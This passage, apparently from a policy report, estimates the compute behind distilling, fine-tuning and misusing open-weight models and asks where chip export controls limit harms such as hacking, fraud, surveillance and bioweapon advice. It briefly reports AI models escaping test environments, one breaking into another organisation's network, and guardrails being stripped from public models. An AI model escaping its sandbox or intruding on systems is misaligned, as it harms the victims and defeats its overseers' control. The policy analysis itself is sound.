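| Writing the examples | 2 × 37 billion × 16 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Fine-tuning the student | 6 × 32 billion × 8 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Original training of the student, by Alibaba | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

Writing the examples and fine-tuning the student together took about 0.08% of the compute used to train the teacher. The student was itself a public model, and Alibaba had already spent slightly more compute on it than DeepSeek had spent on the teacher's base model (last row). Distillation takes so little compute because developers publish small models as well as large ones. Someone who had to train a student from scratch would save very little.

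DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using the kind of reinforcement learning that had produced R1. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47% on the mathematics problems, against 72.6% for the distilled model. For a small model, distillation took less compute than reinforcement learning and gave better results. DeepSeek added that surpassing the best existing models would probably still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

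Developers have since improved the method by having the student write its own answers and the teacher grade every token, so that the student gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. In 2025 Alibaba compared this method with reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and raised the model's score on the same mathematics competition from 55% to 67.6%. Learning from a larger Qwen3 model, which Alibaba had also published, took 1,800 chip-hours and raised the score to 74.4%. At $2 per chip-hour, learning from the larger model costs $3,600.

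The American company Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used both of these refinements on a Chinese public model in 2026. To make its Composer 2 model faster, it trained small extra layers for speculative decoding to reproduce the main model's probabilities. For the next version, Composer 2.5, it used the same model as teacher and student, but gave the teacher a hint about a mistake the student had made. The extra layers only speed up the main model, and the hints correct particular habits, so neither replaced the large model with a small one.

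### Building a stronger model on public weights

A distilled model rarely outperforms its teacher model on the tasks the teacher taught it, so a company that wants a stronger model than the one it downloaded usually has to train it further. Cursor's Composer 2 shows how much compute that can take. Cursor released it in March 2026 without saying which model it was built on. When users found out that it was Kimi K2.5, the model's developer, Moonshot AI, publicly congratulated Cursor. Its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), said that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 through the cloud company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

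Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. Cursor first continued its original training on a large data set consisting mostly of program code. It then used reinforcement learning to adjust all the weights, on realistic programming jobs in simulated copies of its own product. These are the scores, in percent, with the makers' own figures in brackets where they differ:

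| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 76.8 |

Composer 2's largest gain is on Cursor's own test, which consists of jobs its engineers had done with the product. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, it scores only slightly above what Moonshot AI reported for the original model. The training therefore helped mostly with the kind of work it was aimed at. The outside evidence is better for Composer 2.5, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

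Cursor found that reinforcement learning raised both Composer 2's average performance and the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts. The training therefore seems to have enabled the model to solve some problems that it had previously failed every time. Some researchers believe that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent, so that it solves on the first attempt what it would otherwise have solved in one of several. If that were its only effect, the share of problems solved at least once should not have risen.

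OpenAI got a different result in hacking, and the amount of training may be part of the reason. OpenAI had 264 puzzles, while Cursor had a large supply of realistic jobs. A program can often check whether code works or whether an attack on a test machine has succeeded, so somebody with a lot of compute could probably repeat Cursor's approach for hacking. It would be much harder in biology, where the check may be an experiment that takes weeks.

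About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the original Kimi model and the rest into Cursor's own training, Lee Robinson of Cursor said, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor had just faced criticism for not mentioning Kimi and had a reason to stress its own part, but the size of the gains makes a large share plausible. If K2.5 also had 30 trillion training tokens, a round figure, the amounts are:

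Original model: 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion = 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Cursor's part: 3 × 5.8 × 10²⁴ = 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

So Cursor would have used almost as much compute to improve a public model as the earlier estimate for training Kimi K3 from scratch. This would take 100 days on 10,000 chips, each delivering a fifth of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and cost about $48 million at $2 per chip per hour. Starting from a public model saved a quarter of the total compute. Cursor also avoided the failed experiments that come before a successful training run, which these figures don't include.

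Composer 2.5 came out two months later on the same Kimi weights but relied on them for less of its compute. The newsletter handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of the total at 85%, which leaves 15% for the public weights, down from a quarter for the previous model. Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, on ten times the total compute, using a data centre equivalent to a million H100 chips. Politics may have contributed to the move away from public weights, since Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, wrote in November that Cursor may drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. But Cursor also had little compute to replace, because the Kimi weights supplied so small a share of Composer 2.5's total.

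### Where chip controls begin to bind

Converting all of these cases into numbers of chips shows roughly where the limit lies. The last column assumes older chips that each perform 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same work would take fewer of the newest chips.

| Change | Compute after the download (FLOP) | Share of original training | Chips needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning K3 on 100 million tokens with LoRA | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | Two millionths | Eight, for seven hours |
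| Distilling R1 into an existing 32-billion model | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 0.08% | 5 |
| Spending $1 million on gpt-oss | 3.6 × 10²³ | About a quarter | 700 |
| Composer 2 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 300% | 33,000 |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 570% | 63,000 |
| Cursor's next model | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | No download | 740,000 |

Chip controls do not stop anyone who can rent a server from doing the work in the first two rows. Using seven hundred chips for a month is an intermediate case. A company or a state can do it easily, but a criminal group would need a million dollars and a cloud provider that does not ask what the chips are for. The benefit to the group is uncertain, given how little OpenAI's attempt added to the model's hacking ability.

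The controls clearly start to limit developers somewhere between that scale and Composer 2's. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips at the start of 2025. Repeating Cursor's work on Composer 2 would have tied up two-thirds of them for a month, when DeepSeek also needed chips to serve customers and train its next model. Cursor is an American company, so the controls didn't restrict it and it needed only the money to pay for the compute.

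The limit is gradual, however. In the first stage of Composer 2's training, the model's errors on Cursor's own code fell by about the same amount each time the amount of training grew by a given factor. If that holds generally, a developer with a tenth of the compute gets considerably more than a tenth of the improvement. Better algorithms and chips will also move the limit, so work that takes 30,000 chips this year may take a quarter as many next year.

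Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several places than ordinary training, which makes it harder to police. Cursor generated its model's attempts at tasks in separate data centres in the United States and Europe. It compressed each update to the model's trillion weights to a few gigabytes and sent it through ordinary cloud storage, so these centres needed no direct connection to the main training cluster. An inspector looking for one large cluster would have found only part of the operation.

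Finally, the limit applies only to whoever does the training. Cursor offers Composer through its own product, so a competitor would have to pay for the same training to get a similar model. If a company published a model like Composer, others could start from the improved version with a single server.

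## Whether serious harm needs more than a small amount of compute

Someone with a single server can run Kimi K3 and fine-tune it. How much damage that person could do depends on how each kind of harm grows with compute. Advice on making a weapon is either good enough or it isn't, so generating a thousand times more text adds almost nothing. An attack on a computer network becomes more likely to succeed the longer the model works, but the attacker can stop once inside. Fraud grows with the number of people it reaches, though a fraudster may run out of accomplices and bank accounts long before running out of chips. The work that a population of AI agents can do grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips running them.

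### Advice on biological weapons

At 2 FLOP per active weight per token, a 5,000-token answer from K3 takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, or one second on an H800 at full speed. A hosting company would charge less than 8 cents for it. Refusals are a weak obstacle because people can remove them from a public model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make a dangerous virus and start a pandemic, and the model answered.

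*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether beginners could act on such an answer. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no guidance from staff, both groups attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless.

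| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The models helped people get started, and participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

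The trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for beginners.

More compute would probably not have helped the participants. They used between almost no tokens and 1.4 million over the eight weeks, and heavier users did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. At K3's price for output, 1.4 million tokens cost $21. If all 77 people had used that many, the group would have needed 108 million tokens, about as many as the 100-million-token job in the earlier example. Other problems held participants back. The models often gave them wrong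 DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show physical technique.

A real attacker would face some obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of completing one continuous project. But an attacker might have advantages that the participants lacked, such as scientific training or a newer model. Today's best public models do better on written science tests than the models in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

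A future public model might be good enough to make up for a beginner's lack of skill. Anyone who downloaded it could then get that help for a few dollars' worth of computing, which no plausible chip rule could keep from them. An attacker would still need equipment and materials, which governments can control directly.

### Breaking into a computer network

Hacking takes more compute than giving advice because a model has to try things, read the results and try again, often for hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures their hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI planted a weak route in earlier ranges for the model to find, but not in Zero Energy.

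AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models did original security research, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI notes it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

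The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The rental prices used earlier, $2 an hour for an older accelerator and $6 for a B300, turn the costs into a rough number of chip-hours:

| Run | Cost | Time | Older accelerators, at $2 an hour | B300s, at $6 an hour |
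|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | $168 | 15.4 hours | 84 chip-hours | 28 chip-hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | $429 | 42.6 hours | 215 chip-hours | 72 chip-hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | $50 | 5.3 hours | 25 chip-hours | 8 chip-hours |

If OpenAI's prices at least cover its chips, these figures are upper limits for a company that serves many customers at once, but a lone attacker would use the hardware less efficiently. Running eight B300s for 15.4 hours takes 123 chip-hours and costs about $740. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, but even if it needed 64 chips, the cost would be about $5,900. Criminal groups and many individuals could afford that.

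Conditions in the test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test did not show whether a model could avoid detection or stay inside once detected. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, like an attacker who already had a foothold but no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

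*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, gives a more cautious view of what these models can do. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but it did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets and scored only 52% on tasks that required avoiding detection. Better-defended organisations may therefore still be safe from an attack that costs $168, but hospitals and small government agencies are seldom among them.

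Both Astra models are private, so OpenAI still controls who uses them. That protection doesn't depend on chip controls, and it would disappear if somebody published an equally capable model.

#### What current public models can do

Public models did much worse on an easier range. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on it in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best public model at hacking a month earlier, averaged step 11.

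The gap was wider when the models had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. On 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, and K3 trailed Sol on general ability, so K3 would very probably fail there too.

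Each attempt on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens. If 90% of them were stored input, 9% new input and 1% output, K3 would cost about $69 per attempt at Moonshot AI's prices. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, for about $1,500. The one-in-ten figure comes from a single success and could easily be several times too high or too low. In an attack on a real network, the early failures might also alert its owner.

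#### How much more tokens help

AISI often limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls this limit low. Within the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert more than eight hours. It succeeded on every attempt at the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. On AISI's cyber ranges, models were still improving at 100 million tokens, and recent models gained the most from a larger budget.

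So compute does matter here, but in amounts that hardly anyone would find expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the same average price, 2.5 million tokens with GLM-5.2 would cost about $1. Ord's argument that long reasoning makes free weights less valuable is therefore weak for a single attack, because the reasoning costs tens of dollars.

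More tokens also don't help a model that is stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the private model Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. Either way, the attacker needed a better model more than extra chips.

Better models also need fewer tokens for the same work. Under the 2.5-million-token limit, the length of task that frontier models completed 80% of the time doubled about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, and later models exceeded that trend. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at about 40% of GPT-6 Astra's cost. An attack that someone can barely afford with one model may therefore cost much less with its successor.

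The remaining protection comes from the gap in ability between public and private models, and estimates of that gap differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, finds that the best public model, GLM-5.3, is comparable to private models from half a year earlier. An offensive hacking test by the company Vals found a smaller gap. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model came only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a restricted group. If the gap Barry found persists, a public model could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by about the spring of 2027.

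A developer can also reduce a model's dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot AI had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, before release. This helps until someone trains the ability back in or another developer publishes an equally strong model without such limits. Hacking ability is hard to remove because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

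#### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks run largely by AI have happened, but the best-known ones provide little evidence about public models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, lists three. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that its own private model, Claude, had conducted almost entirely. In July 2026 a model under test escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. By mid-August, suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. None of these is a confirmed case of an attacker using a public model. MacCarthy writes that Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

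*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) said that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of public models, but warned against reading this as evidence of safety. The warning is justified because misuse of downloaded models is harder to detect. Anthropic found the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave the developer no usage records, and a victim may never learn which model they used.

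### Images and fraud on a home computer

Chip controls came too late to limit illegal and deceptive images. The image generator Stable Diffusion became public in August 2022, two months before the first American export controls on AI chips. It has about a billion weights, so it fits in the memory of an ordinary gaming card, which can produce a picture in seconds. One picture takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating a few hundred tokens with K3. A gaming card can also fine-tune the model with LoRA.

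To prevent harmful AI-generated pictures of people with chip rules, a government would have to restrict sales of gaming processors and collect the many millions already in people's homes. The controls were never meant to do that. Better chips would let someone make more pictures or longer videos, but a single picture can already do serious harm to the person it shows.

Writing fraudulent messages takes similarly little compute. A 300-word message is about 400 tokens. The laptop program described earlier ran a Kimi model with 48 billion weights at 8.9 tokens a second, fast enough to write about 1,900 such messages a day. If the hosting company did not notice their purpose, a fraudster could generate a million messages for $6,000 at K3's output price. Fraud also requires delivering the messages, getting past spam filters, persuading victims to pay, and moving the money, none of which needs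 accelerators.

Fraud by live conversation needs more compute as the number of simultaneous victims grows, because the model has to keep answering each one. A laptop can manage one or two text conversations at a time. A gang that wanted to talk to 100,000 people at once would need a data centre, though a much smaller model than K3 might be convincing enough.

### Harms that need quantity

Chip controls have the best chance of limiting an attacker who needs many copies of a model at once, such as a state or large criminal organisation that wants 100,000 agents running K3 day and night.

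In the programming sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, a typical turn leaves about 7,500 tokens to process if the chips reuse all the stored input they can. If an agent takes one turn a minute, it needs about 126 tokens a second. A B300 in an efficient installation handles about 2,000:

100,000 agents × 126 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 6,300 chips

The chips also have to remember what each agent is working on. At 142,000 tokens each, 100,000 agents have 14.2 billion tokens of context. A group of 64 B300s that share one copy of K3's weights has room for about 75 million:

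14.2 billion ÷ 75 million × 64 ≈ 12,000 chips

Memory is the tighter limit, so the estimate is about 12,000 B300s. It could be off by a factor of two or three. An operator could use fewer chips by moving the context of waiting agents into ordinary server memory, but agents that took several turns a minute would need more chips.

Renting 12,000 B300s at $6 an hour each costs $1.7 million a day. Buying them, at $500,000 per eight-chip server, costs $750 million. The same calculation gives about 44,000 older chips with 80 GB of memory each, which would draw about 55 megawatts if they used as much power as the chips in Amazon's H100 cluster. No criminal group could easily hide or pay for a cluster this size. A state could do both, but it would have to take the chips from other uses. The work would have occupied almost all of DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips.

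An operator with too few chips to run all the agents it needs could switch to a smaller model, but the agents would then be less capable. Chip controls therefore still limit tasks that require many capable agents, even when the weights are public.

#### Automated AI research

Agents that do AI research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run the agents themselves. If each of the 100,000 agents had one accelerator for training and testing models, the total would rise from 12,000 chips to 112,000. Experiments vary widely in size, and agents could share chips or spend much of their time on theory and code. Even so, a developer short of chips would have to choose between more agents and more experiments. Publishing the weights of a good research agent would let many organisations start automated research, but those with the most chips would make much more progress.

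#### Attacks on many targets

A well-publicised attack gives other organisations a reason to repair the same flaw, so an attacker who wants to hit thousands of targets has to be quick. Suppose a future public model could break into networks like Zero Energy using the same 28 B300-hours as GPT-6.2 Astra. Attacking 10,000 of them would take 280,000 chip-hours, or a year on 32 chips. Attacking all 10,000 at once and finishing in 15.4 hours would take about 18,000 chips.

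Chip controls could therefore spread attacks over a longer period, giving defenders time to install patches. But an attacker with 32 chips could still choose the 50 most valuable targets and attack them all in less than two days. The controls would also help little if one flaw in widely used software gave access to thousands of networks, since the attacker would only have to find it once.

#### Mass surveillance

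Heim and Huang named mass surveillance as a use that chip controls should limit, but reading text takes relatively little computing. The table is based on an assumed speed of 2,000 tokens a second per B300 for K3. The small model has 3 billion active weights, so it needs about a thirty-fifth as much arithmetic as K3.

| Text to read each day | Tokens a day | B300s with K3 | B300s with a small model |
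|---|---|---|---|
| 750 words from each of 100 million people | 100 billion | 580 | 17 |
| 7,500 words from each of 1.4 billion people | 14 trillion | 81,000 | 2,300 |

A state under chip controls could manage everything described here except reading 14 trillion tokens a day with K3. It could instead have the small model read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to K3, which would take about 3,100 chips in total. The small model would miss some things and flag many innocent people, but a repressive government may accept those errors.

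Analysing video from millions of cameras, or running a capable AI agent to monitor each suspect, would take far more compute than analysing ordinary text. Chip shortages could limit these more intensive kinds of surveillance for some years. A government that monitors text is less likely to be limited by chips than by its access to messages and the number of police officers who can act on the results.

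### Which harms chip controls limit

The chip counts in the table are for B300s.

| Harm | Compute needed | Do chip controls bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on biological weapons | A few thousand to about a million tokens, at most about $20 | No. Skill, equipment and materials are the limits |
| Illegal or deceptive images | Seconds on a gaming card | No |
| Fraudulent messages | A laptop for 1,900 a day, or $6,000 per million from a host | No. Delivery and moving the money are the limits |
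| Attack on one weakly defended network | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt, perhaps $1,500 in total with K3 | No |
| Attack on one network like Zero Energy | 28 to about 1,000 chip-hours, once a public model is good enough | No, except by delaying that model |
| Attacks on 10,000 such networks over a year | About 32 chips | Hardly |
| The same attacks within a day | About 18,000 chips | Yes |
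| Reading a population's messages | 17 to 81,000 chips, depending on the model and the amount of text | Only for the most thorough versions |
| 100,000 agents running continuously | About 12,000 chips | Yes. They put it out of most criminals' reach and limit how many agents a state can run |
| Automated AI research with 100,000 agents | About 12,000 chips for the agents, and perhaps 100,000 for experiments | Yes |

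## Whether chip shortages limit large-scale use of public models

Chinese developers are the best test of whether chip controls limit large-scale use, because they publish some of the strongest public models and are short of chips. If Heim is right that controls mainly limit how many copies of a model a country can run, Chinese companies should have trouble serving their customers.

A chip shortage could limit how much people in China use a model, how much people elsewhere use it, or how much its developer can earn and spend on research. There is good evidence that it limits use in China and fairly good evidence that it limits developers' research. There is hardly any evidence that it limits use elsewhere, because anyone with chips can run a published model.

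### Use inside China

Moonshot AI nearly ran out of computing capacity within days of launching Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. In a notice of 19 July, reprinted in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026), the company said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and were approaching the limit of its clusters. It stopped selling new consumer subscriptions, reserved its chips for existing subscribers and promised to reopen sales in batches as new capacity arrived.

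The pause shows that Moonshot was short of chips, but not why. In AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia agrees that Moonshot lacked the chips for the surge, but thinks the main reason was more likely that it had not foreseen K3's popularity. An American company could make the same mistake. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) links the pause to China's wider difficulties with AI chips. The controls probably made the shortage worse, since a company adding capacity "as fast as we can" would presumably have bought Nvidia's best chips if allowed.

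China's overall chip supply is stronger evidence than problems in a single week. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and worked out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in total, and three of them appeared to be running. They inferred from Huawei's estimated chip sales four months before each building opened that the three contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

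A 910C performs about 0.76 times as many operations a second as an Nvidia H100, so the Horinger site has the computing power of roughly 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The range is 3% to 12%, counting only the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

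Comparisons of single sites are more relevant to training than to serving customers, because serving can be spread across chips in many places. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals the capacity of roughly 370,000 H100s.

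Production figures give a better idea of China's chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and rent others abroad, so Huawei's output is only part of their supply.

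The 4% figure slightly understates Huawei's share for inference, because generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Huawei's 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 TB a second, half that of Nvidia's B300, and probably costs about half as much. Assuming the average Nvidia chip has at least as much bandwidth as a B300, counting total bandwidth instead raises Huawei's share in Epoch AI's estimate to about 8%, which still leaves a large shortage.

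Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make. According to China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*, which cites Reuters, ByteDance has booked half of the production of the Ascend 950 series, and Alibaba and Tencent have each ordered hundreds of thousands. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT at a data centre it is building. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which slightly fewer than 1.1 million belong to the 950 series. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, these four companies alone want about 1.1 million chips, although some of the orders may be for 2027.

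Lifting the controls would greatly increase this supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million of them equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. If the Chinese government let companies buy them, Chinese developers could serve far more people, so the controls do limit use inside China.

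#### How far Huawei's chips and better software make up for the shortage

The shortage has not prevented Chinese companies from running popular services. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware in 2025. In December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other companies can therefore now copy the set-up.

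凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's measurements from the live service. Inputs averaged about 98,000 tokens, and the system had already processed and stored about 97% of the input text. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens a second. At full load, each chip could read 26,000 new tokens a second, or 930,000 counting the stored ones. These are good speeds, but Flash is one of DeepSeek's lighter models, and Huawei's chips would be slower with a model of K3's size.

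The stored text explains how a company short of chips can process enormous numbers of tokens. In November, according to a headline in 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), a DeepSeek product called Harness had 1.54 million daily users and consumed 92 trillion tokens a day, or 60 million per user. If all of these were input to V4.1 Flash under the conditions above, the number of chips needed would be:

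930,000 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 80 billion tokens per chip per day

92 trillion ÷ 80 billion ≈ 1,150 chips

The real number must be much higher, because the calculation leaves out generating the answers, busy periods and any requests that go to larger models. But even 20 times as many chips would be only a seventh of the 160,000 that DeepSeek plans to install.

DeepSeek's figures also suggest that the company would buy more chips if it could. It calculates that a chip earns about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at off-peak prices. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, one in constant use earns back its price in about 50 days. Electricity, buildings, networking and idle hours would lengthen that considerably, but few companies would turn down an investment that pays for itself within a year.

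Better software can also make up for some of the missing hardware. Along with K3's weights, Moonshot AI published a faster program for part of the model's attention mechanism. 吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that it speeds up input processing on Nvidia's H20 by a factor of 1.72 to 2.22. In one test, K3 itself rewrote programs of this kind for up to 24 hours and cut the running time of two of them by 55% and 74%. Smaller models also reduce the hardware needed. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. At 4.25 bits per weight, a model of GLM-5.4's size takes up about 400 GB, compared with 1,060 to 1,590 GB for the larger models, so the chips that hold one larger model can hold about three or four copies of the smaller one.

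In a 2025 guest post for ChinaTalk, Venkat Somala suggested that efficiency might cancel out the shortage. DeepSeek's R1 cost about 1/27 as much to run as OpenAI's o1. If Chinese developers were 30 times as efficient and had one-fifteenth of the hardware, they could run twice as much inference as the Americans. But this holds only if Americans keep running o1. Publishing R1 removed most of that advantage, because an American company can download the model, or copy the methods DeepSeek has published, and get the same efficiency on 15 times the hardware.

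Somala's point about idle hardware is better. During a rush to build AI models in 2023, many Chinese companies bought chips they later had little use for. Some of the "10,000-GPU clusters" they announced were separate groups of chips in different places. Such groups are poorly suited to training a frontier model, but each can run copies of a finished one. These chips may therefore be able to serve many of K3's users even if they cannot train its successor.

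#### Smuggled and stockpiled memory

Huawei's production would be much smaller without foreign components. Its main bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI breaks down the year's production by where the memory comes from. The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's performance estimates for each chip, so the total differs slightly from Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000.

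| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 325,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

About two-fifths of Huawei's computing power for the year depends on stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as China's factories supplied, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

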